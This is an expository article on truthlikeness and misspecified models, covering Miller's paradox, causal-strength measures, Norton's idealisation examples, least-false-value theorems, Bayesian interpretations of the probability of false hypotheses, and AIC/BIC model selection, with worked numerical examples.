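Even with a single quantity, the choice of measure can change which of two predictions is closer if one is too high and the other too low. Suppose a car averages 60 kilometres an hour over 180 kilometres, and one person predicts 45 kilometres an hour and another predicts 80. The prediction of 45 is closer on speed, since it is off by 15 rather than 20. But the journey takes three hours, while the prediction of 45 implies four hours and the prediction of 80 implies two and a quarter, so the prediction of 80 is closer on time.

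Miller concluded that no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Eyre (2023) reports in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* that Popper was tempted to say the result showed "physics is tottering". Popper was sure that it was not, but he knew of no general way round the problem. The problem has since been raised outside physics. The philosopher James Joyce argued that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability could always get closer to the truth by adopting degrees of belief that obey those rules. Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, applies a variant of Miller's reversal to the notion of closeness in Joyce's argument.

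### Replies to Miller

Many philosophers answered Miller's weather example by appealing to real features of the world, but that appeal helps less with the cart. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to science to find the real features, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that our best guess at them comes from the basic terms of the best fundamental physics. But the cart's starting position, its speed and its position two seconds later are all ordinary physical quantities, and a physicist can describe the motion equally well by a position and a speed or by two positions.

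Eyre replies that scientists never compare numbers without their uncertainties. An error of 1 metre means little if the measurement is only accurate to within 5 metres. Eyre therefore weighs each error against the measurement's uncertainty, and allows for measurement errors that are correlated. The statistician I. J. Good had sketched a similar reply in 1975.

The cart shows how this works. Suppose a laboratory measures the starting position and the speed independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A's score is then 1² + 1² = 2 and B's is 2² + 1.2² = 5.44, so A is closer. When the laboratory converts its measurements into later positions, it has to convert the uncertainties too. If it has put the start too far forward, it will put both later positions too far forward, so errors in the same direction are to be expected and errors in opposite directions are surprising. For errors u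 and v in the positions after 1 and 2 seconds, the correct score is

5u² − 6uv + 2v².

A's errors of 2 and 3 give a score of 20 − 36 + 18 = 2, and B's errors of 0.8 and −0.4 give 3.2 + 1.92 + 0.32 = 5.44. These are the same scores as before, so the ranking doesn't change. Eyre proves that this always happens when the conversion is linear and the errors follow a normal distribution, and argues that it holds more widely.

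However, the ranking now depends on the instruments. Suppose the laboratory photographs the cart after 1 second and after 2 seconds instead, again with independent uncertainties of 1 metre. A scores 2² + 3² = 13 and B scores 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8, so B wins in either description, although neither the cart nor the theories have changed. Eyre's score measures how well a theory agrees with a particular set of measurements, which is useful, but it is not what Popper wanted to define. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) makes much the same distinction between a theory's agreement with the available observations, which can change when scientists revise their uncertainties, and its closeness to the truth, which Popper meant to stay fixed.

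Models that give probabilities avoid the reversal more cleanly. Relabelling the outcomes changes neither the model's probabilities nor the true ones, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same. Changing from one set of continuous quantities to an equivalent set multiplies both probability densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio on which the divergence depends. But a theory that predicts only exact values must be given probabilities, usually by assuming a spread of errors. The divergence is also an average over the circumstances in which the data arise, so, like the squared error, it would rank the two straight lines differently for x between 0 and 1 than for x between 0 and 2.

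### Predictions, equations and causes

All these comparisons judge a model by the values it predicts, but a model can predict the right value for the wrong reason. Suppose that in one week rain raises the level of a reservoir by 10 centimetres and a leak lowers it by 10. An empty model, with no rain and no leak, correctly predicts no change. A detailed model, in which rain adds 9 centimetres and the leak removes 8, predicts a rise of 1 centimetre. If engineers then repair the leak and the same amount of rain falls, the level rises by 10 centimetres. The detailed model predicts a rise of 9 centimetres, while the empty model still predicts no change.

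*Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling* (2017) warns that models of the environment may fit particular data by chance or through ad hoc patching. It recommends asking what a model reveals about the relationships between processes, as well as whether its predictions are right. This is hard in practice because the interactions between components are part of what a complex model describes, so modellers can't take it apart and run each component separately.

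Another option is to compare the equations. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context* (2017) distinguishes two ways in which one model of a random process can approximate another. The models may give similar probabilities for each step from one state to the next, or for whole histories. If the step-by-step probabilities match exactly, so do those of the histories, but a small mismatch can build up. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day, and nobody repairs it. A model without breakdowns gets each day's probabilities right to within 0.001, but it gives the machine a 100 per cent chance of still working after 1,000 days, when the real chance is about 37 per cent. In chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, errors build up much faster.

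At first, a colony of bacteria that will eventually run out of food grows almost exactly like one with unlimited food, so two quite different equations can fit the early counts equally well.

In *Verisimilitude*, Northcott (2013) proposes that a model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes at work in a given situation. Northcott's *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008) defines the strength of a cause as the effect with the cause minus the effect without it. The strength of a kick, for instance, is how much further the ball goes than it would have gone without the kick. In the reservoir, the rain has a strength of +10 centimetres and the leak −10. The detailed model gets these strengths wrong by 1 and 2 centimetres, and the empty model by 10 and 10, so by this measure the detailed model is closer to the truth despite its worse prediction.

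Northcott brings in causes because we can't use logic to tell a serious error from a trivial one. A model of the ball's flight that omits the kick and one that omits the Moon's pull each leave out one cause, but only omitting the kick ruins the model. Northcott's doctoral thesis, *Approximate truth and causal strength in science* (2004), argues that earlier measures of truthlikeness fail partly because they lack a general way to weight such errors.

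The drawback of this measure is that only models of particular situations can be closer to the truth. Newton's theory as a whole has no score, because gravity is a strong cause in some situations and a negligible one in others. Northcott accepts this and concludes that scientists are mastering particular problems, but that it makes no sense to say science in general is getting nearer to the truth. Anyone who wants to credit Newton's theory with the success of thousands of separate models will find this conclusion too modest.

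Comparing causal models also requires choosing how to combine errors. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) measures the distance between two causal models by the largest difference between the states they produce. It deliberately doesn't specify how to measure the difference between two states, but notes that this choice is crucial to how good an approximation looks.

### Approximations and stand-in systems

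Modellers often describe a complicated system by taking a quantity to a limit, such as zero friction or infinitely many particles. Norton (2012) argues in *Approximation and Idealization* that they may be producing either an approximation or an idealisation. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system. An idealisation, in Norton's sense, is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. Norton does not use the word to mean a false assumption.

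A falling body can illustrate both. If air resistance is proportional to speed, a body of unit mass dropped from rest reaches a speed of

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

after time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. When k is small, the first term, gt, is a good approximation early in the fall. With k at 0.1 per second, it gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, when the true speed is 9.3. After ten seconds it gives 98, and the true speed is 62. The modeller can stop there, with an inexact statement about a real body in air. Or the modeller can introduce a stand-in, a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt.

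The assumption of no air is false but harmless early in the fall. *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi 2015) suggests explaining why such assumptions do no damage by showing that the prediction would still have succeeded if they had been false in a different way. Changing k from 0 to 0.01 lowers the predicted speed after one second by only about half a per cent. The empty reservoir model does badly by this standard, because its perfect prediction would have been out by 5 centimetres if it had included a leak of 5 centimetres and still no rain.

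Norton's main point is that there may be no system, even an imaginary one, that an approximation describes exactly. The number of bacteria in a growing colony is always whole, so a smooth exponential curve is slightly wrong, but its percentage error shrinks as the colony grows. Even so, the curve doesn't exactly describe an infinite colony, because for infinitely many bacteria the growth law would reduce to "infinity equals infinity".

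In other cases the limit system exists but has the wrong properties. Norton lengthens a ball of radius 1 in two ways. He cuts it in half and inserts a straight cylinder, which makes a capsule, or he stretches the whole ball in one direction, which makes an ellipsoid. As their length grows without limit, both shapes turn into an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. Norton compares their ratios of surface area to volume. In the table, a is the length of the capsule's straight part, or half the length of the ellipsoid.

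| | Capsule | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| a = 100 | 2.01 | 2.36 |
| Value that the ratio approaches | 2 | 3π/4, about 2.356 |
| Ratio for the infinite cylinder | 2 | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good approximation of a long capsule but not of a long ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gets longer, any fixed stretch around its middle approaches a cylinder, but the ellipsoid as a whole still tapers. Its ratio therefore converges to 3π/4, which differs from the cylinder's ratio. For a very long ellipsoid, 3π/4 is the better approximation.

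The mismatch can be much worse in physics. Norton considers a row of equal masses joined by springs, all at rest. If the row is finite, it stays at rest until something disturbs it. An infinite row obeying the same equations can start moving by itself, which violates the conservation of energy. To see how, write xₙ for the displacement of mass n. With unit masses and springs, Newton's law gives

xₙ₊₁ = (acceleration of mass n) + 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

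Norton gives masses 1 and 2 a motion that starts from rest, with speed, acceleration and every further rate of change equal to zero at the first instant. The equation then determines how mass 3 must move to drive mass 2, how mass 4 must move to drive mass 3, and so on along the row in both directions. This motion is impossible in a finite row, because nothing lies beyond the last mass to drive it, but it is possible in an infinite row, which has no last mass. Physicists who work with infinite systems add conditions that rule out such behaviour. Norton thinks this shows that the finite systems take precedence, since physicists adjust the infinite ones to match them.

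Norton uses the distinction to challenge a common view of boiling and other phase transitions. The physicist Leo Kadanoff wrote that a phase transition "requires an infinite system". Norton replies that physicists can derive the sudden change by taking the limit of the properties of finite systems. Norton's simple model is the curve (x/L)²ⁿ, which is smooth for every whole number n. With n at 1,000, its value is about two billionths when x is 1 per cent below L, and more than 400 million when x is 1 per cent above. A curve that jumps from zero to infinity at L describes this very well without involving an infinite system. A real pot of water contains finitely many molecules, so on this view it boils through a continuous change that is too abrupt to distinguish from a jump. Norton argues that if experimenters could establish that the change was truly discontinuous, they would have refuted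 the atomic theory of matter.

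## Theorems on fitting one wrong model to more and more data

In Norton's examples, the system changes on the way to the limit, as the capsule or the row of masses gets longer. Statisticians more often study a limit in which the system and the model stay the same and only the amount of data grows. More data can't make a wrong model right, but the fitted values usually still converge, and a short argument shows what they converge to.

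### Why the fit settles on the least false model

Suppose an analyst times n customers in a queue. The times X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ come from a true distribution p. The analyst describes them with a family of distributions q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and p may not belong to the family. The method of maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the recorded times most probable. This is also the θ with the highest average log-likelihood,

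Aₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ ln q_θ(Xᵢ).

This is the average log-loss with the sign reversed, so maximum likelihood picks the member of the family that has the lowest log-loss on the data so far.

For a fixed θ, Aₙ(θ) is the average of ln q_θ(Xᵢ) over the n observations. By the law of large numbers, this average tends to its expected value under the true distribution p, A(θ) = E[ln q_θ(X)], as n grows. This holds even if p is not in the family.

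The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q_θ from the truth is

D(p‖q_θ) = E[ln p(X)] − E[ln q_θ(X)] = E[ln p(X)] − A(θ).

The first term is the same for every θ, so the θ that maximizes A(θ) also minimizes the divergence. The analyst's estimate is the θ where Aₙ peaks, and as Aₙ approaches A, this θ approaches the one where A peaks. The estimate therefore converges to the parameter of the family member with the smallest divergence from the truth. Statisticians call this member the least false model and its parameter the least false or pseudo-true value. If the true distribution belongs to the family, the smallest divergence is zero and the least false value is the true one.

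Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, gives the example of an exponential distribution with rate θ, for which ln q_θ(x) = ln θ − θx. If the true mean is μ, the expected value of ln q_θ(x) is ln θ − θμ, which is highest when θ = 1/μ. So an exponential curve fitted to enough positive data ends up with the correct mean, whatever the true shape of the distribution.

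The argument requires that the observations be independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the expected values be finite. Aₙ must also approach A over the whole range of θ at once, because otherwise the peak of Aₙ could stay far from the peak of A even if Aₙ approached A at each separate θ. Finally, A must have a single highest peak. This condition fails for a fair coin when the only candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, because the two tie and the estimate can keep switching between them.

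Peter Huber proved in 1967 that maximum likelihood estimates converge in this way under mild conditions. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Hirotugu Akaike pointed out in 1972 that Huber's limit is the point of smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. The econometrician Halbert White developed the theory further in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), and his later book on the subject covers observations that depend on one another. In his review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that some kinds of misspecification prevent convergence even to the best approximation.

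### A normal curve fitted to waiting times

Suppose the waiting times are exponential with a mean of 1 minute, and the analyst fits a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. An exponential distribution with mean 1 also has a standard deviation of 1, so the average squared distance of a waiting time from m is 1 + (m − 1)². The expected log-loss is then

½ ln(2π) + ln s + [1 + (m − 1)²] / (2s²).

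For any s, this is lowest at m = 1. That leaves ln s + 1/(2s²), which is lowest at s = 1. With enough data, the analyst will report a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and both are exactly right. Hjort notes that a fitted normal curve gets these two quantities right whatever distribution the data come from. But the analyst can also use the fitted curve to estimate other quantities.

| Question | Truth | Fitted normal curve |
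|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Median wait | 0.69 | 1 |
| Chance of a wait below zero | 0 | 16% |
| Chance of a wait above 2 minutes | 13.5% | 15.9% |
| Chance of a wait above 4 minutes | 1.8% | 0.13% |
| Chance of a wait above 6 minutes | 0.25% | 0.00003% |
| Chance that 100 waits add up to more than 120 minutes | 2.8% | 2.3% |

A manager can safely use the curve to plan how long 100 customers will take. But a manager who used it to budget for refunds to anyone who waits more than 4 minutes would expect to pay one customer in 740 and end up paying one in 55. This error occurs even though the curve is the best in the family and the analyst has fitted it perfectly.

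The best normal curve gives 16 per cent of its probability to negative waits, which can't happen. Log-loss scores a model only on what does happen, so impossible outcomes worsen the score only by taking probability away from possible ones. The fitted curve's divergence from the truth is 0.419. Cutting off the negative part and scaling up the rest would reduce the divergence to 0.246, so the negative waits account for less than half of the error. The resulting curve wouldn't be normal, though, so it isn't in the analyst's family of models.

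The analyst could choose a different normal curve to suit the second manager. Keeping the mean at 1 and raising the standard deviation to 1.44 gives the right chance of a wait above 4 minutes. But this curve has a larger divergence, 0.52, gets the standard deviation wrong, and puts 24 per cent of its probability on negative waits.

A wrong family can still be the better choice when examples are limited. Hjort worked on software for classifying symbols on maps. If the software assumes a wrong family for each class, its error rate generally settles above the lowest achievable rate, however many examples it gets. Methods that assume no fixed family can reach the lowest rate, but they need far more examples and may do worse until they have them.

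### What the corrected standard errors correct

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The usual formula assumes that the model is correct, and Huber and White replaced it with one that doesn't. For a single parameter, the estimate's variance around the least false value is approximately

K / (nT²),

where T is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak and K is the variance of its slope there. If the model is correct, K equals T and this reduces to the usual 1/(nT). With several parameters, T and K are matrices and the formula becomes T⁻¹KT⁻¹/n. Statisticians call it the sandwich formula because K sits between two copies of the same thing.

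For the mean of the waiting times, K and T are both 1, so the usual formula works. For the standard deviation, T is 2 but K is 8, because exponential data contain more extreme values than normal data. With 400 customers, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.035, while the correct figure is 0.071. If an analyst used the usual formula to compute 95 per cent intervals for the standard deviation, only about 67 per cent of them would contain the least false value. K and T are equal when the model is correct, so White used the gap between them to test for misspecification.

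David Freedman's *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, published in the 2010 collection *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, argues that the correction hardly matters when a model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, the correction gives an accurate margin of error around a number that is "likely to be meaningless", except perhaps as a description of the data. Reid's lecture slides (2024) summarize Huber and White's approach as changing the goal of the inference and then carrying on more or less as usual.

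Freedman's dilemma doesn't quite apply to the waiting times, because the normal model, though badly wrong about them, has the mean and standard deviation as its parameters, and these are meaningful whatever the distribution. His complaint applies more strongly to regression, where the least false value may depend on how the data were collected. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) shows that the least false value in logistic regression minimises a weighted average of divergences, one for each value of the inputs, with more weight on inputs that occur more often. Andreas Buja and co-authors warn that slopes in ordinary linear regression also depend on the distribution of the inputs when the true relationship isn't a straight line. The two lines fitted earlier to y = x² had slopes of 1 and 2 because they covered different ranges of x. With enough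 data, two teams working on those ranges would report these different slopes, each with a tiny and correct standard error.

The result of fitting a wrong model also depends on the method used. If the waiting times were normal, the sample mean and the sample median would settle on the same number, and an analyst could use either to estimate the centre of the curve. With exponential times, the mean settles on 1 and the median on 0.69. Hjort makes the same point about beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If the true distribution is not in that family, maximum likelihood and the simpler method of matching the mean and variance nearly always settle on different beta distributions.

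The least false model is the best only by the standard of log-loss. In *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, the philosopher Olav Vassend (2018) describes an engineer who models the top wind speed of a tropical storm as a straight-line function of its lowest air pressure. The engineer wants to build something that will survive the worst storms, so the line should have the smallest possible maximum error. But if the engineer assumes normal measurement errors, maximum likelihood converges on the line with the smallest average squared error as data accumulate. For y = x² between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest maximum error is y = x − 1/8 and the line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6, so collecting more data will not lead the engineer to the line that suits the purpose.

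### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every member of the family instead of picking one, but the same divergences determine the outcome. After n observations, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds on one member against another by e raised to n times the difference in their average log-likelihoods. As n grows, that difference approaches the difference in their divergences. For the gambler's two coin models, it is 0.511 − 0.020, or about 0.490 per flip. After 100 evenly split flips, the odds are e⁴⁹ to 1, or about 2 × 10²¹ to 1, which matches the gambler's result from counting heads and tails.

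Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of parameter values as data accumulate. The set depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior (the probabilities the learner starts with). It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong it may contain several values, and the posterior may never settle on one of them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single value.

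These early results didn't cover families too rich to describe with a fixed number of parameters, such as all smooth curves. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to many of these and also worked out how fast the posterior closes in on the least false model. Besides independent draws from a fixed distribution, their main theorem has three conditions that can be put in words:

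- The best member of the family must have a finite divergence from the truth. An exponential model fails this if some of the data are negative, because it gives negative values no probability at all.
- The prior must give enough probability to members close to the best one. A learner who rules out that region at the start can't get there later.
- The family must not be too complex for the amount of data. If it contains too many distinguishable alternatives, some will fit well by chance.

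Kleijn and van der Vaart also show what can happen in regression when a scientist estimates how the average of y depends on x and wrongly assumes that the errors around the average are normal. In the settings they cover, the posterior still converges on the true relationship, provided the prior allows for it. However, Grünwald and van Ommen have built a regression experiment in which a wrong assumption about the noise leads to poor predictions.

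The posterior can also understate the uncertainty about the least false value. In large samples, its spread follows the usual standard error formula, not the corrected one. A Bayesian fitting the normal curve to 400 waiting times would therefore be about twice as sure of the curve's standard deviation as the data justify.

### When to act on the least false value

The mean waiting time is a fact about the queue, and the normal model happened to estimate it correctly. Economists often want to know a fact of this kind, such as the average effect of a training programme on wages, but their models may estimate it incorrectly. White warned that the estimate from a wrong model "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

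In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a decision-maker should act as though the pseudo-true value were the true one. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the model's errors. They mostly consider models with more constraints on the data than parameters, so the constraints can conflict.

For example, suppose three natural experiments, each with unlimited data, put the effect of a training programme at £4, £5 and £6 a week. The economist's model assumes that all three measure the same effect, so it must be wrong. If the economist weights them equally, the pseudo-true value is £5, which minimises the sum of squared discrepancies. That minimum, called J, is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. But if all three experiments share a flaw that adds £3 to their estimates, the true average effect is £2. The disagreement between the experiments is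 evidence only about the errors they don't share.

A Bayesian's conclusion should depend on her prior beliefs about the model's errors. Andrews and colleagues consider beliefs that treat every direction of error alike, so that a shared flaw is as probable as a disagreement of the same size, once the errors have been weighted. They find that she becomes certain of the pseudo-true value in a limiting case. She has to start out almost sure that the errors are tiny, and her probabilities for larger errors have to fall very quickly, as in a normal distribution. When she then sees the experiments disagree, she concludes that the errors are no bigger than the disagreement requires. This rules out a shared flaw, so the effect must be £5.

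Slight changes in her beliefs about the errors can remove her certainty. Suppose she gives even a one-in-a-million chance to some fixed, broader set of beliefs about them. If she was sure enough that the errors were tiny, the disagreement she sees is so improbable under her main beliefs that she ends up relying entirely on the broader ones. If instead her probabilities for large errors fall off slowly, she stays uncertain in proportion to the disagreement, however small she expected the errors to be. Andrews and colleagues conclude that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases.

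They offer an interval for the true value instead:

pseudo-true value ± t × σ × √(J / (k − p)).

Here k is the number of constraints, p is the number of parameters, σ depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom. In the example, k is 3, p is 1, σ is 0.577 and t is 4.30 for a 95 per cent interval, which gives £5 ± £2.50. If the experiments had given £3, £5 and £7, J would be 8 and the interval would be twice as wide. A scientist would make the same calculation from three noisy measurements, but here the noise comes from the model's errors and more data won't reduce it.

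A common alternative is to assume a limit on the total error and report every value consistent with that limit, but the answer then appears more precise when the experiments disagree more. Suppose the economist assumes that the squared errors add up to at most 9. Results of £4, £5 and £6 then allow any effect within about £1.50 of £5, while results of £3, £5 and £7 allow only those within about £0.60, because the disagreement uses up most of the permitted error. The interval that Andrews and colleagues propose is more sensible because it gets wider as the disagreement grows.

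But their 95 per cent is an average over what the decision-maker thought possible before seeing the data, so it may not hold in a particular case. It also depends on treating all directions of error alike. Three experiments that agreed exactly on £5 would give an interval of zero width, even if all three were off by the same £3.

### What the probability of a false hypothesis means

The gambler started with even odds on two models of a coin and ended up almost certain of one. If the gambler knew from the start that both were false, it isn't clear what those odds meant. The probability of a hypothesis is normally the probability that it is true, so a hypothesis known to be false should get zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so by this standard the gambler could not have learned anything.

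Vassend calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) and argues that scientists run into it all the time. Researchers who reconstruct the history of languages, for instance, assign probabilities to family trees in which languages split instantly and the branches never influence each other again. They know that languages borrow from their neighbours, so they know every tree on their list is false.

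One solution would be to assign the probability to a different statement, such as "0.6 is the best value on the list". Vassend objects that Bayes' rule requires the probability of heads if the statement is true, and this statement doesn't determine it. If the list contains 0.6 and 0.9, for example, 0.6 is the best value both for a fair coin and for a coin that never lands heads.

Vassend proposes keeping the probability attached to the hypothesis but interpreting it as the probability that the hypothesis is closer to the truth than any other under consideration. Since one of the hypotheses will normally be the closest even if they are all false, the probabilities can sensibly add up to 1.

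The starting probabilities then depend on how one measures closeness, and therefore on what the model is for. Vassend returns to the engineer's straight lines for wind speed. Suppose the engineer knows that wind speed changes only gradually with pressure. If closeness means a small maximum error, some steep lines can't be the closest, and the engineer should give them a probability of zero. If closeness means touching the true curve somewhere, steep lines do well because they are more likely to cross it. The engineer's knowledge of storms is the same in both cases, but the rational starting probabilities differ. Most Bayesians would find this hard to accept, because they keep what a person believes separate from what the person wants.

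The proposal also doesn't explain why Bayes' rule should produce the right probabilities. The Bayesian who fitted a normal curve to 400 waiting times could report a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of the closest normal curve, but in repeated samples only about 67 per cent of such intervals would contain that standard deviation. Vassend accepts that the new reading may sometimes justify a different updating rule.

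Another objection is that the probability of being closest ignores how close the other hypotheses are. Suppose the gambler has three models of a coin, in which the probability of heads is 0.6, 0.61 and 0.99. The gambler is 90 per cent sure that the coin is fair and thinks that otherwise it has two heads.

| Model | Probability of being closest | Divergence if the coin is fair | Divergence if it has two heads |
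|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.020 | 0.511 |
| 0.61 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.494 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1.614 | 0.010 |

The 0.61 model is never the closest, so it gets a probability of zero, although it is almost as good as the 0.6 model in either case. The 0.99 model comes second, but it is terrible if the coin is fair. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999999 would leave the middle column unchanged but raise the model's divergence for a fair coin to 6.2, and more nines would raise it without limit. So a gambler who can't use the top-ranked model and takes the runner-up may get an arbitrarily bad one. Even a runner-up that is the second closest to the truth can be far from it. Averaging the divergences would rank the models sensibly, but like Niiniluoto's expected truthlikeness, it requires a list of the possible truths, which Vassend points out scientists usually lack.

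### Supposing that one of the models is true

On a second reading, the probability of the 0.6 model is how probable it would be if one of the models on the list were true. Vassend credits this idea to the philosopher Jan Sprenger and argues that it is equivalent to the probability that the model is closest to the truth. To work out what would be the case if one of the models were true, you consider the possible world most like ours in which one of them is. Any ranking of worlds by their likeness to ours also ranks hypotheses by their closeness to the truth, and vice versa. The model that is true in the nearest such world is therefore the one closest to the truth.

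Niiniluoto replied in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2021) that Vassend's intuition about the two readings is "basically correct" but the technical details need elaboration and correction. He recommends the tools in his book *Truthlikeness* for combining closeness to the truth with Bayesian probabilities.

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true: a positive probability for a hypothesis expresses a belief that it may be true, the hypothesis belongs to a larger statistical model, and scientists know, or think it likely, that this larger model is false. Sprenger gives up the first claim and treats every probability in a Bayesian analysis as conditional on the unstated assumption that the larger model is correct. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", wouldn't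 help, because it would have to take nearly all the probability, leaving too little to tell the other hypotheses apart.

The supposition settles some probabilities but not others. If you suppose that a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time and that the flips are independent, you have to give two heads in a row a probability of 0.16, whatever you think of the real coin. But supposing that the coin has some fixed chance of heads doesn't tell you how probable each value of that chance is. Vassend saw this as a gap in the proposal. Sprenger replies that subjective Bayesians have always allowed people to start from different probabilities, and that Vassend's notion of closeness to the truth is one acceptable way to choose them.

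Sprenger's reading is the easier of the two to defend, since it claims less. On this reading, the gambler's near-certainty is harmless because it means only that if the coin were one of the two on the list, it would almost certainly be the 0.6 coin. But the gambler still has to decide how to bet on a real coin that may be neither. Sprenger compares this to an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball without air resistance and then uses experience to correct the answer. Sprenger says that how to make such corrections is an open question for every kind of model, not a special problem for Bayesians.

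### Checking the model against the data

In their 2013 paper *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi put less weight on the probabilities of models. They argue that a statistician should use Bayes' rule to fit a model, test the fitted model against the data, and replace or extend it when it fails. The posterior describes what follows from the model, and the test comes from outside the model. This procedure is close to Box's loop, with Bayes' rule used for the fitting.

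A test can show that a model is wrong even when the posterior favours it. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the gambler is more certain than ever of the 0.6 model. But a 0.6 coin would give 500 heads or fewer in only about one in ten billion runs of 1,000 flips, so the gambler can reject the model without having thought of a fair coin. The normal curve for waiting times can be rejected with even less data. It implies that about one wait in six is negative, so the chance of seeing no negative waits among 20 customers is about 3 per cent.

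But the analyst has to choose a test that the model can fail. A test that compares the mean and standard deviation of the data with those of the fitted normal curve will pass with any number of customers, because the fitting made them match. Like Bayes' rule, a failed test doesn't provide a replacement model.

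## Theorems on sequences of wrong models and on prediction without a true model

A statistician who uses only one wrong family of models can't do better than its least false member, no matter how much data come in. But if the family grows with the data, the error can go to zero even if every model along the way is false.

### A staircase that approaches a line

Suppose the true relationship is the line y = x for x between 0 and 1. A modeller who doesn't know this approximates it with a staircase of k flat steps of equal width. The modeller has n measurements of y at evenly spaced values of x, each with random noise of variance 1, and sets the height of each step to the average of the measurements within it.

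The staircase is wrong partly because a flat step can't follow a slope. Even with every step at its best height, the average squared gap between the staircase and the line is 1/(12k²). The heights are also wrong because they come from noisy data. Each step has n/k measurements, so the expected squared error of its height is k/n. The total is about

1/(12k²) + k/n.

Adding steps reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is smallest when k³ = n/6.

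| Steps | Squared error with 6,000 measurements | Squared error with 6,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0835 | 0.0833 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.00083 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.000025 |
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.00017 |

With a thousand times as much data, the best number of steps rises from 10 to 100 and the error falls by a factor of 100. A staircase never matches the line exactly, but with enough data the modeller can make the error as small as they like, provided the number of steps grows at a suitable pace. If it stays at 10, the error never falls below 0.00083, and if the modeller adds a step for every ten measurements, the noise alone keeps the error at 0.1.

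A modeller who had thought of fitting a straight line would have had an error of about 2/n. With 6,000 measurements, that is 7.5 times smaller than the best staircase's error, and with 6,000,000 it is 75 times smaller. The staircases also converge only in height. However many steps a staircase has, it is flat except at its jumps, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere, while the true slope is 1.

The best model for a given amount of data can be much simpler than the truth. Suppose the truth is itself a staircase with 1,000 equal steps, and a modeller who knows this estimates all 1,000 heights from 6,000 measurements. Each estimate averages only six noisy numbers, so the squared error is 0.167. A single flat line does better than this correct 1,000-step model, with an error of about 0.083, and a ten-step staircase has an error of only about 0.0025. The 1,000-step model becomes the best choice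 only after about two billion measurements, because until then merging two neighbouring steps reduces the error from noise by more than it increases the error from misfit. This is a reason to prefer economical models, as Box did, even if the world is complicated.

### Choosing a model from the data

The modeller can't use the rule k³ = n/6, because it depends on the slope of the unknown line. Picking the staircase that fits the measurements most closely doesn't work either. With 6,000 measurements, the average squared gap between the data and the fitted staircase is about 0.9992 for 10 steps and 0.9833 for 100, so this method would pick 100 steps over 10. But 10 steps predict new measurements better, with an average squared gap of about 1.0025 compared with 1.0167 for 100. The fitted heights partly follow the noise, which lowers the average squared gap by k/n on the old data and raises it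 by k/n on new data. Adding 2k/n to the gap on the old data therefore gives the gap on new data.

Akaike generalized this correction in 1973. His criterion, known as AIC, picks the model with the lowest value of

−2 ln L + 2p,

where L is the highest probability the model can give to the data and p is its number of adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, replaces 2p with p ln n. With 6,000 measurements, ln n is 8.7, so BIC's penalty is more than four times as large. On average, AIC's score for the staircases is lowest at 10 steps and BIC's at 5, where the error is 0.0042 instead of 0.0025. With 6,000,000 measurements BIC favours about 41 steps, and its error is more than twice AIC's.

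BIC does better than AIC when the true model is on the list and the aim is to find it. Suppose a statistician flips a fair coin and compares "the coin is fair" with "the coin has some bias, to be estimated". AIC wrongly picks the second model whenever the share of heads is more than 1.41 standard errors from a half, which happens 16 per cent of the time, however many flips the statistician makes. BIC's threshold is √(ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of flips, so it makes this mistake about 0.9 per cent of the time after 1,000 flips and 0.02 per cent after a million.

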